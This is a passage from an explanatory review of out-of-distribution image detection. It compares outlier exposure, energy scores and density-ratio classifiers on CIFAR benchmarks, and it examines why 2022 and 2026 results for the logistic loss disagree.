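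Cleaning the reference doesn't remove this advantage, because two sets can have no images in common and still have very similar distributions. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), which trains detectors on large sets of outlier images, removed every Tiny Images picture that appears in CIFAR to keep training and test images disjoint. Zhang and colleagues describe a stricter version that also drops pictures from the classes of CIFAR, LSUN and Places.

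Bitterwolf and colleagues' experiments show how much the source of the reference matters. In each case, the network learned the ten CIFAR-10 classes and had one extra output for telling ID images from reference images. The table gives the AUROC of that extra output:

| Reference | New images from the reference set | SVHN | CelebA | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Images | 0.988 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.948 |
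| OpenImages | 0.9995 | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.683 |
| SVHN | 1.000 | – | 0.651 | 0.552 |

Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute the better results with Tiny Images to the fact that CIFAR was drawn from it. A lack of breadth is unlikely to explain the weak result of OpenImages on CIFAR-100, since OpenImages contains nearly nine million varied photographs. Chance doesn't explain it either, since five runs with OpenImages averaged 0.678 with a standard deviation of 0.013. The training procedures did differ slightly, however, as the OpenImages runs used additional random alterations of the images.

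The shared source could help because the reference images may cover the kinds of picture that appear in CIFAR-100. It may also keep the classifier from learning shortcuts, because ID and reference images with the same processing differ only in content.

The OpenImages results are what we would expect if the classifier had relied on differences in image processing. It recognized new OpenImages pictures almost perfectly but reached only 0.808 on Tiny Images and 0.683 on CIFAR-100, which were both processed the same way as CIFAR-10. However, Bitterwolf and colleagues do not think OpenImages has obvious giveaways of this kind, and no experiment has shown whether the classifier used them. Resizing both reference collections with the CIFAR procedure would test this directly.

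Tiny Images also helps on test sets from other sources, such as OpenImages, where the classifier trained against it had an AUROC of 0.914. Another experiment used a group of ImageNet animal classes as the ID set and the rest of ImageNet as the reference. The test images came from other sources, and the AUROC was 0.976 on flower photographs and above 0.998 on aircraft and on cars. However, these test sets are easy, and the rest of ImageNet contains many vehicles.

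Zhang and colleagues' AUROCs of 0.982 on SVHN and 0.965 on CelebA probably depend little on the choice of Tiny Images, since OpenImages did almost as well on both sets. Their 0.859 on CIFAR-100 was measured under favorable conditions. The closest comparison with another broad reference is a classifier that Bitterwolf and colleagues trained on OpenImages without class labels, which had an AUROC of 0.586 on CIFAR-100. The two studies also differ in network and training, so the gap of 0.27 is only a rough guide to the effect of the reference.

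The pattern is similar with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD. The network with the extra output reached 0.766 with Tiny Images but 0.478, no better than guessing, with OpenImages. Anyone building a detector for other images can expect results closer to those with OpenImages, unless they have a large collection from the same source as the ID images.

Even for CIFAR, Tiny Images is becoming harder to justify as the reference set. Its creators withdrew it after Birhane and Prabhu drew attention to offensive pictures in it, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found no established replacement that works as well. Researchers still use a cleaned subset of 300,000 images, though training against it does not guarantee a good detector. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) reports near-OOD AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.54 for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 against this subset.

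## Is training on outlier images the same as estimating a density ratio?

Many OOD detectors are trained on outlier images but aren't described in terms of density ratios. They use a network that classifies images, for example into the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and add a loss that makes it less confident on a large set of outlier images. In theory, several of these methods rank images exactly as a binary classifier between ID images and outliers would. The score from outlier exposure, the best-known method, also depends on how clearly an image belongs to one of the classes. On near-OOD images, this class information can matter more than the density ratio.

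### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced the method in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. It builds on an older detector that scores an image by the network's largest class probability, called its confidence. A network that has seen only ID images is often confident about pictures that show none of its classes, so outlier exposure adds a second term to the training loss:

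$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log q_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\Big[-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log q_k(x)\Big].$$

Here $q_k(x)$ is the network's probability for class $k$, $y$ is the correct label, $K$ is the number of classes and $\lambda$ is a weight. The outliers serve as the reference set. The outlier term is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability, $1/K$.

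Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned trained classifiers for ten epochs with this loss. The outliers were Tiny Images for the CIFAR sets and a 22,000-class version of ImageNet for larger photographs. The average AUROC over many test sets rose from 0.893 to 0.978 with CIFAR-10 as ID, from 0.731 to 0.879 with CIFAR-100, and from 0.665 to 0.906 with Places365.

Training on outliers also works without class labels. For a PixelCNN++ density model of CIFAR-10, the added loss penalized the model unless its negative log-likelihood was at least one bit per pixel higher for each outlier than for an in-distribution image. This raised the AUROC from 0.158 to 0.758 on SVHN and from 0.524 to 0.685 on CIFAR-100. The model still outputs a density, but training no longer fits that density to CIFAR-10 alone.

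### Training the energy

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced the confidence with a different summary of the network's logits $f_k(x)$, called the energy:

$$E(x) = -\log\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}.$$

A low energy marks an image as familiar. Confidence depends only on the differences between logits, while energy also depends on their overall level. In one example, a network's confidence was 1.00 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for an SVHN image, but the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

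The energy can be used as a score without training on outliers. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, it reduced the share of OOD images accepted from 51% to 33%, averaged over six far-OOD sets. The average AUROC improved much less, from 0.909 to 0.919.

The classification loss does not force the energy to follow the density of the input, although Liu and colleagues describe the two as aligned. Adding the same number to all of an image's logits changes its energy but not its class probabilities, so the loss stays the same. InfoNCE leaves a similar term undetermined in its critic. If the energy of an ordinary classifier does follow the density, this must result from how networks happen to learn.

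Outliers remove this freedom. The training loss of Liu and colleagues adds

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\max(0, E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[\max(0, m_{\text{out}}-E(x))^2\big]$$

to the classification loss, with a weight. It penalizes ID images with an energy above $m_{\text{in}}$ and outliers with an energy below a higher value, $m_{\text{out}}$. With Tiny Images as outliers, the share of OOD images accepted fell to 3.3% for CIFAR-10, compared with 8.5% for outlier exposure. For CIFAR-100 the shares were 48% and 58%, and a Gaussian distance on the features of a network trained without outliers did about as well, at 54%.

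### What the two losses estimate

Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what each method would compute with unlimited data and a network that can represent any function. All their results involve the ideal output of a binary classifier, which is $D^*(x) = r(x)/(r(x)+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on the outliers and $r$ is again the ratio of ID density to reference density.

Now take outlier exposure at a single image $x$. The image turns up as an ID image with label $k$ at a rate proportional to $p_{\text{ID}}(x)\,p(k\mid x)$, where $p(k\mid x)$ is the true class probability given that the image is ID. It also turns up as an outlier, with weight $\lambda\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ and a target of $1/K$ for every class. Adding the two contributions and dividing by the total weight, $p_{\text{ID}}(x)+\lambda\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)$, gives

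$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[D^*(x)\,p(k\mid x) + \frac{1-D^*(x)}{K}\Big]\log q_k(x).$$

The brackets sum to one over the classes, so this is an ordinary cross-entropy with the brackets as its target. It is lowest when $q_k(x)$ equals the bracket for every $k$. Writing $c(x)$ for the largest of the true class probabilities, the confidence of the ideal network is therefore

$$\max_k q_k(x) = \frac1K + D^*(x)\Big[c(x)-\frac1K\Big].$$

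The score depends on the density ratio through $D^*$, but it also depends on $c$. An image gets a high score only if it looks more like the ID set than like the outliers and clearly belongs to one class.

The energy loss gives a simpler result. Since the overall level of the logits does not affect the class probabilities, the network can fit the classes and the energy independently. Between the two margins, the expected energy loss at $x$ is proportional to

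$$D^*(x)\,(E-m_{\text{in}})^2 + (1-D^*(x))\,(m_{\text{out}}-E)^2.$$

(This takes $D^*$ with equal weight on ID images and outliers.) Setting the slope in $E$ to zero gives

$$E(x) = D^*(x)\,m_{\text{in}} + (1-D^*(x))\,m_{\text{out}}.$$

As $D^*$ rises from 0 to 1, the energy falls linearly from $m_{\text{out}}$ to $m_{\text{in}}$, so ranking by negative energy is the same as ranking by the density ratio and uses no class information. In effect, this part of the loss fits a binary classifier using squared error on its probabilities, one of the strictly proper losses that recover the ratio.

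A third approach adds the outliers to the classifier as one extra "background" class. The ideal probability of that class is $1-D^*$, so it too contains exactly the density ratio. Scoring by the largest probability among the real classes instead gives $D^*(x)\,c(x)$.

Three made-up images show how the rankings can differ. The table assumes ten classes, $\lambda = 1$ and energy margins of −23 and −5.

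| Image | Ratio $r$ | $D^*$ | $c$ | Negative energy | Outlier exposure | $D^* \times c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical and clear | 9 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 21.2 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Very typical, torn between two classes | 99 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 22.8 | 0.50 | 0.495 |
| Equally common in both sets, clear | 1 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 14.0 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The energy ranks the ambiguous image highest, as the density ratio does. Outlier exposure ranks it lowest, below an image whose ratio is 99 times smaller. If the OOD images encountered in use came from the same distribution as the training outliers, the energy would rank the images correctly and outlier exposure would not.

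Bitterwolf and colleagues give an example where the confidence fails. Suppose a network has to name the country that issued a one-euro coin, and half the photographs show the side that all countries share. For those photographs, the correct prediction is a probability of $1/K$ for every country. If the outliers are poker chips, outlier exposure trains the network to make the same prediction for them, so its confidence cannot separate the chips from those coins. A binary classifier can, and so can $D^* \times c$, which is $1/K$ for those coins and close to zero for the chips.

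### The same network and the same outliers

These results apply to ideal networks. To test real ones, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained the methods with the same architecture (a small wide residual network), the same outliers (OpenImages) and largely the same schedule. The exception was the energy detector, which they only fine-tuned for ten epochs from an already trained classifier.

The binary classifier was trained in two setups. The first used a separate network and no class labels. The second added an output to a network that also learned to classify the ten CIFAR-10 classes, as in the comparison of reference sets. In this shared network, each task had its own loss, so the tasks affected each other only through the shared weights.

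| Detector | Ideal ranking depends on | SVHN | CelebA | CIFAR-100 | Mean of seven OOD sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier confidence, no outliers | Classes | 0.935 | 0.857 | 0.896 | 0.919 |
| Binary classifier alone | Ratio | 0.964 | 0.959 | 0.586 | 0.890 |
| Binary output of shared network | Ratio | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.683 | 0.925 |
| Energy | Ratio | 0.969 | 0.999 | 0.769 | 0.932 |
| Background class | Ratio | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.796 | 0.950 |
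| Outlier exposure | Ratio and classes | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.900 | 0.973 |
| Shared network, $D \times c$ | Ratio and classes | 0.987 | 0.997 | 0.897 | 0.973 |

(AUROC with CIFAR-10 as ID.)

On far-OOD sets such as SVHN and CelebA, the binary classifier alone clearly improves on the ordinary classifier and comes fairly close to outlier exposure. On CIFAR-100, the binary classifier is barely better than guessing. Outlier exposure does well there, but so does the ordinary classifier, which was trained without outliers. Nearly all of outlier exposure's success on CIFAR-100 therefore comes from training on the class labels rather than on the outliers.

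Combining the two kinds of information matters more than sharing a network. Bitterwolf and colleagues used the outlier-exposure formula to combine the output of the separate binary classifier with the confidence of the separate ordinary classifier, and got a mean AUROC of 0.964. Sharing the network raised this only to 0.973. But the shared training also helped each part on its own. The confidence of the shared network's class outputs had a mean AUROC of 0.955, although the loss for those outputs did not use outliers.

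With CIFAR-100 as ID, class information hurt detection on SVHN. Outlier exposure reached 0.895, against 0.947 for the binary classifier alone and 0.974 for the binary output of the shared network. Many ID images are hard to assign to one of a hundred classes, which lowers their scores. On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure did better than the binary classifier alone, 0.760 against 0.501. The ordinary classifier again matched outlier exposure, at 0.761.

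The results differ when the outliers come from the same source as the ID images. With Tiny Images as the outliers, outlier exposure and the binary output of the shared network both scored 0.948 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.878 for an ordinary classifier. Multiplying the binary output by the class confidence raised the score only to 0.951. A density ratio can therefore be enough for near-OOD detection, at least when the reference set is this favorable and the network also learns the classes.

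The four detectors in the table whose ideal ranking depends only on the ratio should all give the same AUROC. On CIFAR-100 they range from 0.586 to 0.796. Chance is not the reason, since the results for the shared network's binary output and for the background class varied little over five runs. One plausible cause is the way each network builds its estimate. The log-odds that an image is not background are

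$$\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{f_k(x)} - f_{K+1}(x),$$

so an image that excites none of the class outputs already counts as unfamiliar, even if the background output has learned nothing about it. The separate binary output has to learn this from the outliers.

Estimating the ratio directly has a practical advantage when few images are labeled, because the binary output can train on the unlabeled images too. Bitterwolf and colleagues also tried labeling only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images, and outlier exposure as they ran it used only those. With OpenImages as outliers and 95% of ID images accepted, outlier exposure accepted 86% of OOD images on average, compared with 28% for the binary output.

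### A few random photographs as outliers

In anomaly detection, the ID set often contains only one kind of object. In that case $c(x)$ is always 1, so a binary classifier has no class information to exploit, and its performance depends on how well it estimates the density ratio.

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, tested this on a standard benchmark that treats one class of a dataset as ID and the rest as OOD. The training outliers were Tiny Images without the CIFAR images for CIFAR-10, and ImageNet images from outside the 1,000 standard classes for a 30-class ImageNet benchmark. An ordinary binary classifier had a mean AUROC of 0.961 on CIFAR-10 and 0.977 on ImageNet, compared with 0.943 and 0.916 for CSI, the contrastive detector that uses no outliers.

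Ruff and colleagues compared the binary classifier with a "hypersphere" classifier, which outputs

$$D(x) = e^{-\lVert \phi(x)\rVert^2},$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the network's feature vector. Training with cross-entropy pulls ID images toward the origin and pushes outliers away. The ideal $D$ is the same as for any other binary classifier, but this form builds in the assumption that ID images occupy a compact region. It scored 0.959 and 0.973, so the assumption made little difference when outliers were plentiful.

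With only 64 random outliers, the binary classifier beat the best result at the time on the ImageNet benchmark (0.857). Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) found in *Exposing Outlier Exposure* that about 256 were enough to beat CSI as well. The outliers did not have to be varied. A network trained to tell automobiles from beavers was competitive at detecting images of anything other than an automobile, although no test image showed a beaver.

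Ruff and colleagues suspect that each photograph contains informative features at many scales, from fine texture to overall layout. When they blurred the outliers to test this, the AUROC fell quickly, even with slight blurring. This fits their explanation, but blurring only the outliers also gives the classifier an easy way to recognize them, which alone could have caused the drop.

Liznerski and colleagues also trained classifiers with a single outlier image. They used test AUROC to search for the best and worst images, so the results show what is possible rather than typical performance. On ten ImageNet classes, the best image gave an AUROC of 0.793 with the hypersphere classifier and 0.755 with the binary classifier. The worst image gave the binary classifier 0.263, far below chance. With randomly chosen outliers, the hypersphere classifier generally did better when there were fewer than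 about 8 on CIFAR-10 or 32 on ImageNet.

Outliers helped much less in several other settings:

- On photographs of manufactured objects with defects, such as scratched screws, the binary classifier scored about 0.66 and the hypersphere classifier about 0.70. Specialized methods reach about 0.99.
- On textures, the binary classifier scored 0.733, and on 200 species of birds 0.841.
- On handwritten digits, it needed many outliers, while the hypersphere classifier did well with one.
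- When the ID set combined all classes but one, both classifiers needed more outliers than with a single ID class.

The successes also came under favorable conditions, because in both main benchmarks the outliers and the test images come from the same large collection, as in the comparisons of reference sets for CIFAR.

Training details can also matter a great deal. Hendrycks, Mazeika, Kadavath and Song reported in 2019 that a binary classifier with the focal loss, a variant of cross-entropy, reached only 0.561 on the ImageNet benchmark. Ruff and colleagues got 0.975 with the same loss and outliers. They could not be certain why the results differed because the earlier code was not public, but they suggest that the earlier batches may not have contained equal numbers of ID images and outliers.

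### Do the detectors only learn the outliers they have seen?

The main objection to all of these methods is that nobody can collect examples of everything unfamiliar, so a detector may learn to recognize little beyond the outliers it was trained on. *Topological Structure Learning for Weakly-Supervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) similarly argues that such methods depend heavily on the size and diversity of the outlier set, and that a large set free of in-distribution images is hard to obtain.

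Good evidence supports the objection when the outliers are narrow or artificial. Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by distorting images with noise, but the network memorized the noise pattern and detected new OOD images no better than before. Using CIFAR-10 as the outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly helped either. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' experiments with SVHN as the outliers, outlier exposure detected new SVHN images perfectly but reached only 0.883 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.878 for a classifier trained without outliers.

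Class information does reduce the problem, since the shared network's binary output reached only 0.552 in the same test. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend $D \times c$ as the safest score when the OOD images are unknown.

Defenders of outlier exposure reply that training on a broad set of real photographs as outliers helps a classifier detect other kinds of outliers too. In Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments, a house-number classifier exposed to natural photographs got better at flagging emojis and other icons, with the AUROC rising from 0.964 to 0.998. More diverse outliers helped up to a point. When CIFAR-100 classes served as outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier, the average area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of detection, was 0.785 with ten classes, 0.851 with thirty and 0.853 with fifty. A sample of 50,000 Tiny Images worked almost as well as a much larger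 one.

Choosing outliers that resemble the ID images is only a partial answer. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to the outliers that were difficult for the network, it got better at detecting the hardest OOD images but slightly worse at detecting noise.

Both sides seem to be right, but about different test sets. Training on broad outliers reliably improves detection of far-OOD images, including kinds absent from the outlier set. For near-OOD images and subtle defects, the gain depends on whether the outliers happen to show the relevant differences. With OpenImages as outliers, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 is 0.900. This is within the range of 0.892 to 0.906 that contrastive detectors reach without outliers or labels, although those detectors use other networks.

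Large pretrained models have further weakened the case for training on outliers. Liznerski and colleagues scored images with CLIP by comparing their similarity to two captions, "a photo of a" followed by the class name, and "a photo of something". If CLIP's similarities are read as density ratios, this score ranks images by their density under the first caption divided by their density under the second, which serves as the reference. Without any training images, the method reached 0.985 on the CIFAR-10 benchmark and 0.971 on the birds, but only 0.590 on handwritten digits.

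Fine-tuning CLIP as a binary classifier with outliers raised these results to 0.996, 0.975 and 0.960. The outliers helped most where CLIP's own ratio was poor. However, CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images, which probably include many of the objects labeled unfamiliar in the benchmark.

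## Where have these estimators stayed near chance, and is the comparison fair?

A binary classifier trained from scratch without class labels can detect out-of-distribution images only through its estimate of the density ratio. Two groups have trained such classifiers to tell CIFAR-10 from a cleaned set of 300,000 Tiny Images, and their results conflict. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.859 on CIFAR-100. In *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026), Chen, Zhao and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.53 for the same loss on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

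### Eight methods with the same reference images

Chen and colleagues ran their comparison to test OS-DRE, a new score-based estimator, and included two older score-based estimators, DRE-∞ and D³RE. Score-based methods follow the density along a path of intermediate distributions between the reference and the ID images. The other five methods fit the ratio directly from ID and reference images, as a classifier does.

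Training used raw pixels, with no pretrained features. With CIFAR-10 as ID, the near-OOD sets were CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and the far-OOD sets were MNIST and SVHN. With CIFAR-100 as ID, CIFAR-10 took the place of CIFAR-100. This is the OpenOOD split without two of its far-OOD sets, Textures and Places365. The results are means over three random seeds:

| Method | Near-OOD AUROC, CIFAR-10 as ID | Near-OOD AUROC, CIFAR-100 as ID | AUPR-OUT, CIFAR-10 as ID | AUPR-OUT, CIFAR-100 as ID |
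|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Logistic | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| NCE | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| InfoNCE | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| PW-DRE | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| DRE-∞ | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| D³RE | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| OS-DRE | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset, all five direct methods stayed close to chance on the near-OOD sets. The standard deviation over seeds was at most 0.02 for each method, so variation between seeds does not explain the failure.

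The AUPR-OUT columns look better but add little information. AUPR-OUT is the area under the precision-recall curve with OOD images as the positives, and an uninformative score gets an area equal to the share of OOD images in the test. With the full SVHN test set (26,032 images) as OOD and the full CIFAR-10 test set (10,000 images) as in-distribution, that share is 0.72, so a value of 0.67 can be close to chance.

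The five direct losses range from the logistic loss, which emphasizes small ratio values, to PW-DRE, which emphasizes large ones using one of Zellinger's polynomial weights. Their results were all within 0.01 of each other, so changing the emphasis made almost no difference in this experiment. The NCE row adds little independent evidence, because NCE reduces to the logistic loss when the reference density has no known formula.

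With CIFAR-10 as ID, OS-DRE scored 0.92 on the far-OOD sets and 0.89 overall, across the near-OOD and far-OOD sets. Chen and colleagues write that chi-square, logistic and InfoNCE did not exceed 0.60 overall. OS-DRE's overall score is the midpoint between its near-OOD and far-OOD scores. If the same is true of the other three methods, they scored at most about 0.67 on the far-OOD sets.

No method did well with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution dataset, and the best AUROC was 0.61. DRE-∞ scored 0.51, slightly below the classifiers, so following a path of distributions was not enough by itself. The plotted scores for CIFAR-100 and the near-OOD images overlapped heavily under DRE-∞ and the direct methods, while D³RE and OS-DRE separated them somewhat better.

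OS-DRE's main advantage over D³RE is speed. It took 37.6 seconds for the CIFAR-10 evaluation, about as long as the classifiers, while D³RE took 285.5. OS-DRE's accuracy is modest compared with contrastive detectors such as CSI and SSD, which reach about 0.9 on CIFAR-100 without class labels or reference images.

### The 2022 classifier did as well as OS-DRE

The loss formula cannot explain the gap between 0.859 and 0.53, because both classifiers minimize the logistic loss. The choice of test sets probably doesn't explain it either. If the 2026 classifier had also reached 0.859 on CIFAR-100, its AUROC on TinyImageNet would have to be 0.20 for the plain average to be 0.53. A classifier that detects CIFAR-100 so well is unlikely to misrank 80% of pairs on another set of everyday objects.

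The other results are easier to reconcile. Zhang and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.982 on SVHN, which is compatible with a far-OOD average of 0.67 if the AUROC on MNIST was 0.36. An AUROC that low could occur because handwritten digits resemble neither CIFAR-10 nor most of the reference images. The 2022 study did not test its CIFAR-10 classifier on MNIST.

With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution set, the 2022 classifier scored 0.644 on CIFAR-10. If the 2026 score on CIFAR-10 were the same, the 2026 average of 0.52 would require 0.40 on TinyImageNet, which is low but not absurd. The clearest disagreement is therefore on one pair of datasets, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

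The older result also makes OS-DRE look less impressive. With CIFAR-10 as ID, OS-DRE's near-OOD AUROC of 0.86 is about the same as the 2022 classifier's 0.859 on CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-100 as ID, its 0.61 is slightly below the classifier's 0.644 on CIFAR-10. The comparison is only approximate because the 2026 figures also include TinyImageNet, but OS-DRE has a large advantage only over the classifiers in the 2026 experiment. Chen and colleagues cite the 2022 study for the task and the reference set but leave its figures out of their results table.

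The 2026 benchmark is good evidence that all five direct losses failed under one training protocol. The logistic loss did far better under another protocol with the same kind of reference set, so the benchmark does not establish that these losses must fail.

### Differences in training

| | Zhang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 300,000 cleaned Tiny Images | 300,000 cleaned Tiny Images |
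| ID images added to the reference | Yes | Not stated |
| Network for the logistic loss | WideResNet-28-10 | ResNet, 11.2 million parameters |
| Noise on the images | Standard deviation 0.1 | Variance 0.005 (standard deviation about 0.07) |
| Optimizer | Stochastic gradient descent, momentum 0.9, learning rate 0.01 | Not stated |
| Batch size | 256 | 768 |
| Runs | 5 | 3 |
| OOD test sets for CIFAR-10 | SVHN, CIFAR-100, LSUN, CelebA | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, MNIST, SVHN |

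The network is the most visible difference. A WideResNet-28-10 has about 36.5 million parameters, more than three times as many as the 2026 classifiers. The extra size would not necessarily help, because a larger network can also memorize more of its training set. Bitterwolf and colleagues' small shared network did better still on CIFAR-100 with Tiny Images as the reference, though also learning the CIFAR-10 classes may have compensated for its size.

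The difference in noise looks minor if the stated values are right. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 0.1 corresponds to about 26 of the 255 gray levels, and 0.07 to about 18. Zhang and colleagues found that training with noise worked much better than training without it, but they did not compare different amounts of noise, so we can't tell from their experiment whether a reduction from 26 levels to 18 would matter.

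The ID images in the reference could matter more, because they limit how much a classifier gains by memorizing its training set. If the 2026 classifiers were trained without this mixing, they lacked that protection, but it is unknown how much the mixing contributed to the 0.859.

The optimizer and batch size are harder to judge. For the same number of epochs, a batch three times as large means a third as many weight updates, though a longer run or a higher learning rate could compensate. Fewer updates are also not necessarily worse for OOD detection, since further training may only make the classifier more confident about images it has already seen.

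### The network changed along with the loss

The 2026 comparison has a problem even without the older study. According to Chen and colleagues, the direct losses used a ResNet, such as ResNet-18. Joint score matching, the training method for the score-based OOD runs, used a U-Net. If so, the jump from 0.54 to 0.85 coincides with a change of network as well as method.

A ResNet classifier shrinks the image in stages and averages the remaining features into one vector. A U-Net also shrinks the image, but then expands it back to full size, using shortcut connections to recover fine detail. The two networks can therefore learn different features from the same images. In joint score matching, the U-Net also had to learn how the log density changes with each pixel.

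The results table lists 11.2 million parameters for every method except OS-DRE, which has 11.4 million. A simple difference in capacity is therefore unlikely, but similar size does not make the networks equivalent. It is also unclear whether the networks were all as described, because 11.2 million is the usual size of a ResNet-18 for CIFAR. Either the U-Net was built to match that size or some score-based runs used a ResNet instead.

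A public code repository, Hoemr's *OpenDRE*, pairs losses with networks in the same way. It covers DRE-∞, D³RE and all five direct losses, and it lists D³RE and a related method from the same research group as its core papers. Its suggested command for NCE on CIFAR-10 uses ResNet-18, while the one for D³RE or DRE-∞ uses a U-Net. Both commands specify 1,000 epochs, batches of 768, a learning rate of 0.001 and a noise setting of 0.005. Comparing the results of the two commands therefore means changing both the loss and the network.

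These commands are instructions for users and may differ from the settings behind the published table. For example, Hoemr describes the noise setting as a standard deviation, while the paper gives 0.005 as a variance. If 0.005 were the standard deviation, the noise would be about 14 times weaker than in the paper and would shift a pixel by only about 1.3 gray levels. Classifiers trained that way would have almost none of the noise that helped in 2022. The README alone does not show which value the published runs used.

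The U-Net is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If DRE-∞ also used it, as the suggested command does, the same network produced AUROCs of 0.59 and 0.85 with two score-based methods. The U-Net could still be necessary for the higher AUROC. Testing this requires training a ResNet with a score-based method and a U-Net with a classifier loss.

Hoemr includes an example of the first combination, using D³RE on ResNet-18 with FashionMNIST as the in-distribution dataset. The second may require new code, since the only models the README lists that output the ratio directly are residual networks.

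OS-DRE also blurs the distinction between losses, because its training algorithm has an optional term that computes the log ratio for ID and reference images and adds the logistic loss to the score-matching loss. If the OOD runs used this term, they compared the logistic loss alone with both losses together. OS-DRE's result would then be evidence for combining the losses, but little evidence that the logistic loss is unsuitable. However, D³RE came within 0.01 of OS-DRE, so the optional term is probably not essential.

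The methods may also have received different amounts of tuning. D³RE and OS-DRE, the two methods that did well, come from the research group that ran the benchmark. Chen and colleagues describe adapting the path between distributions for OOD detection and report that this helped on near-OOD images. Classifiers can benefit from adaptation too. The 2022 study adapted them with noise, mixed-in ID images and a wide network, but the parameter counts show that the 2026 classifiers did not use that network.

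### Evidence from other experiments

Near-chance results for label-free classifiers also appear outside the 2026 benchmark. Bitterwolf and colleagues' separate binary classifier stayed close to chance on the CIFAR pairs, although its reference, OpenImages, is less favorable for CIFAR than Tiny Images is.

By contrast, Ruff and colleagues' binary classifiers did well with Tiny Images as the reference set, but only one CIFAR-10 class was in-distribution. A standard binary loss with this reference set can therefore work without class labels, at least on that task.

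Ruff and colleagues suspected that an earlier group got a much lower result because its training batches contained unequal numbers of ID images and outliers. This explanation is less likely for the 2026 results if the classifiers ran on code like OpenDRE. Hoemr notes that OpenDRE's batches often pair reference images with ID images, which would keep the classes balanced.

*Learning Unnormalized Statistical Models via Compositional Optimization* (2023) tests NCE, also with CIFAR-10 as ID and with SVHN, CIFAR-100, LSUN and interpolated CIFAR-10 images as the test sets. But its reference is Gaussian noise, and it scores images by the estimated ID density, not the ratio. It is therefore not a replication, and its results don't show whether a ratio to natural images can detect OOD images.

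Zhang and colleagues (2022) plotted the test AUROC after every epoch but do not state how they chose the epoch for their tables. Picking the epoch with the highest test AUROC would raise the figures. The curves were fairly stable with noise, so the effect is probably small compared with a gap of more than 0.3.

Their comparison with outlier exposure also needs care. Their outlier exposure figures come from the PixelCNN++ density model, not from the much stronger version that uses an image classifier and needs class labels. This affects how impressive 0.859 looks, but it does not make the measurement wrong.

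### The missing experiments

The most useful experiment would apply the complete 2022 recipe to the 2026 test sets. Zhang and colleagues released their code, and OpenDRE documents many of the same options. Hoemr recommends WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR, sets the default noise to 0.1 and provides a mode that uses the 2022 study's four OOD test sets. The user has to supply the file of 300,000 reference images.

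If this classifier scored about 0.86 on CIFAR-100, the low result would be due to the 2026 protocol, whereas a score of about 0.53 would mean that the 2022 figure needs explaining.

Several smaller experiments could then locate the cause:

- Starting from the 2022 recipe, change only the network, then only the noise, the ID mixing, the optimizer or the batch size. Some of these may matter only in combination, such as a smaller network without mixing.
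- Train the logistic loss and D³RE on both a ResNet and a U-Net. With four results, one could separate the effect of the loss from that of the network.
- Train OS-DRE with and without its logistic term, keeping everything else the same.
- Report CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, MNIST and SVHN separately. An average near 0.5 can hide one good result and one inverted ranking.

Chen and colleagues do include ablations, but these vary the internal settings of OS-DRE. They do not vary the loss and the network independently.

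Without any new training, one could also test whether the saved classifiers can tell Tiny Images they have not seen from CIFAR-10 test images. If a classifier can't, it has learned little that generalizes even to its own reference distribution. If it can, the failure is specific to the OOD sets. Bitterwolf and colleagues' shared network passed this check and also detected CIFAR-100 well.

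## Why can a classifier separate its training images and still rank new ones badly?

The 2022 and 2026 classifiers had the same loss and the same kind of reference, but only the 2022 one did well on near-OOD images. Research on density ratios suggests four ways such an estimate can fail: the two distributions may be too far apart, the network may overfit, the test images may lie far from all the training images, or the network may rely on a shortcut. Any of these would let a classifier separate its training images almost perfectly. But not all of them would make it rank new images badly, and not all could explain why one classifier failed when another trained on similar data did not.

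### Order and magnitude

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a large error in the estimated ratio can leave it unchanged while a smaller error can lower it. Suppose an ID image has a true log ratio of 3 and an OOD image has a true log ratio of 2. An estimator that returns a tenth of every log ratio gives them 0.3 and 0.2, which is still the correct order. An estimator with errors of only 0.6 could give them 2.4 and 2.6, which ranks the OOD image above the ID image.

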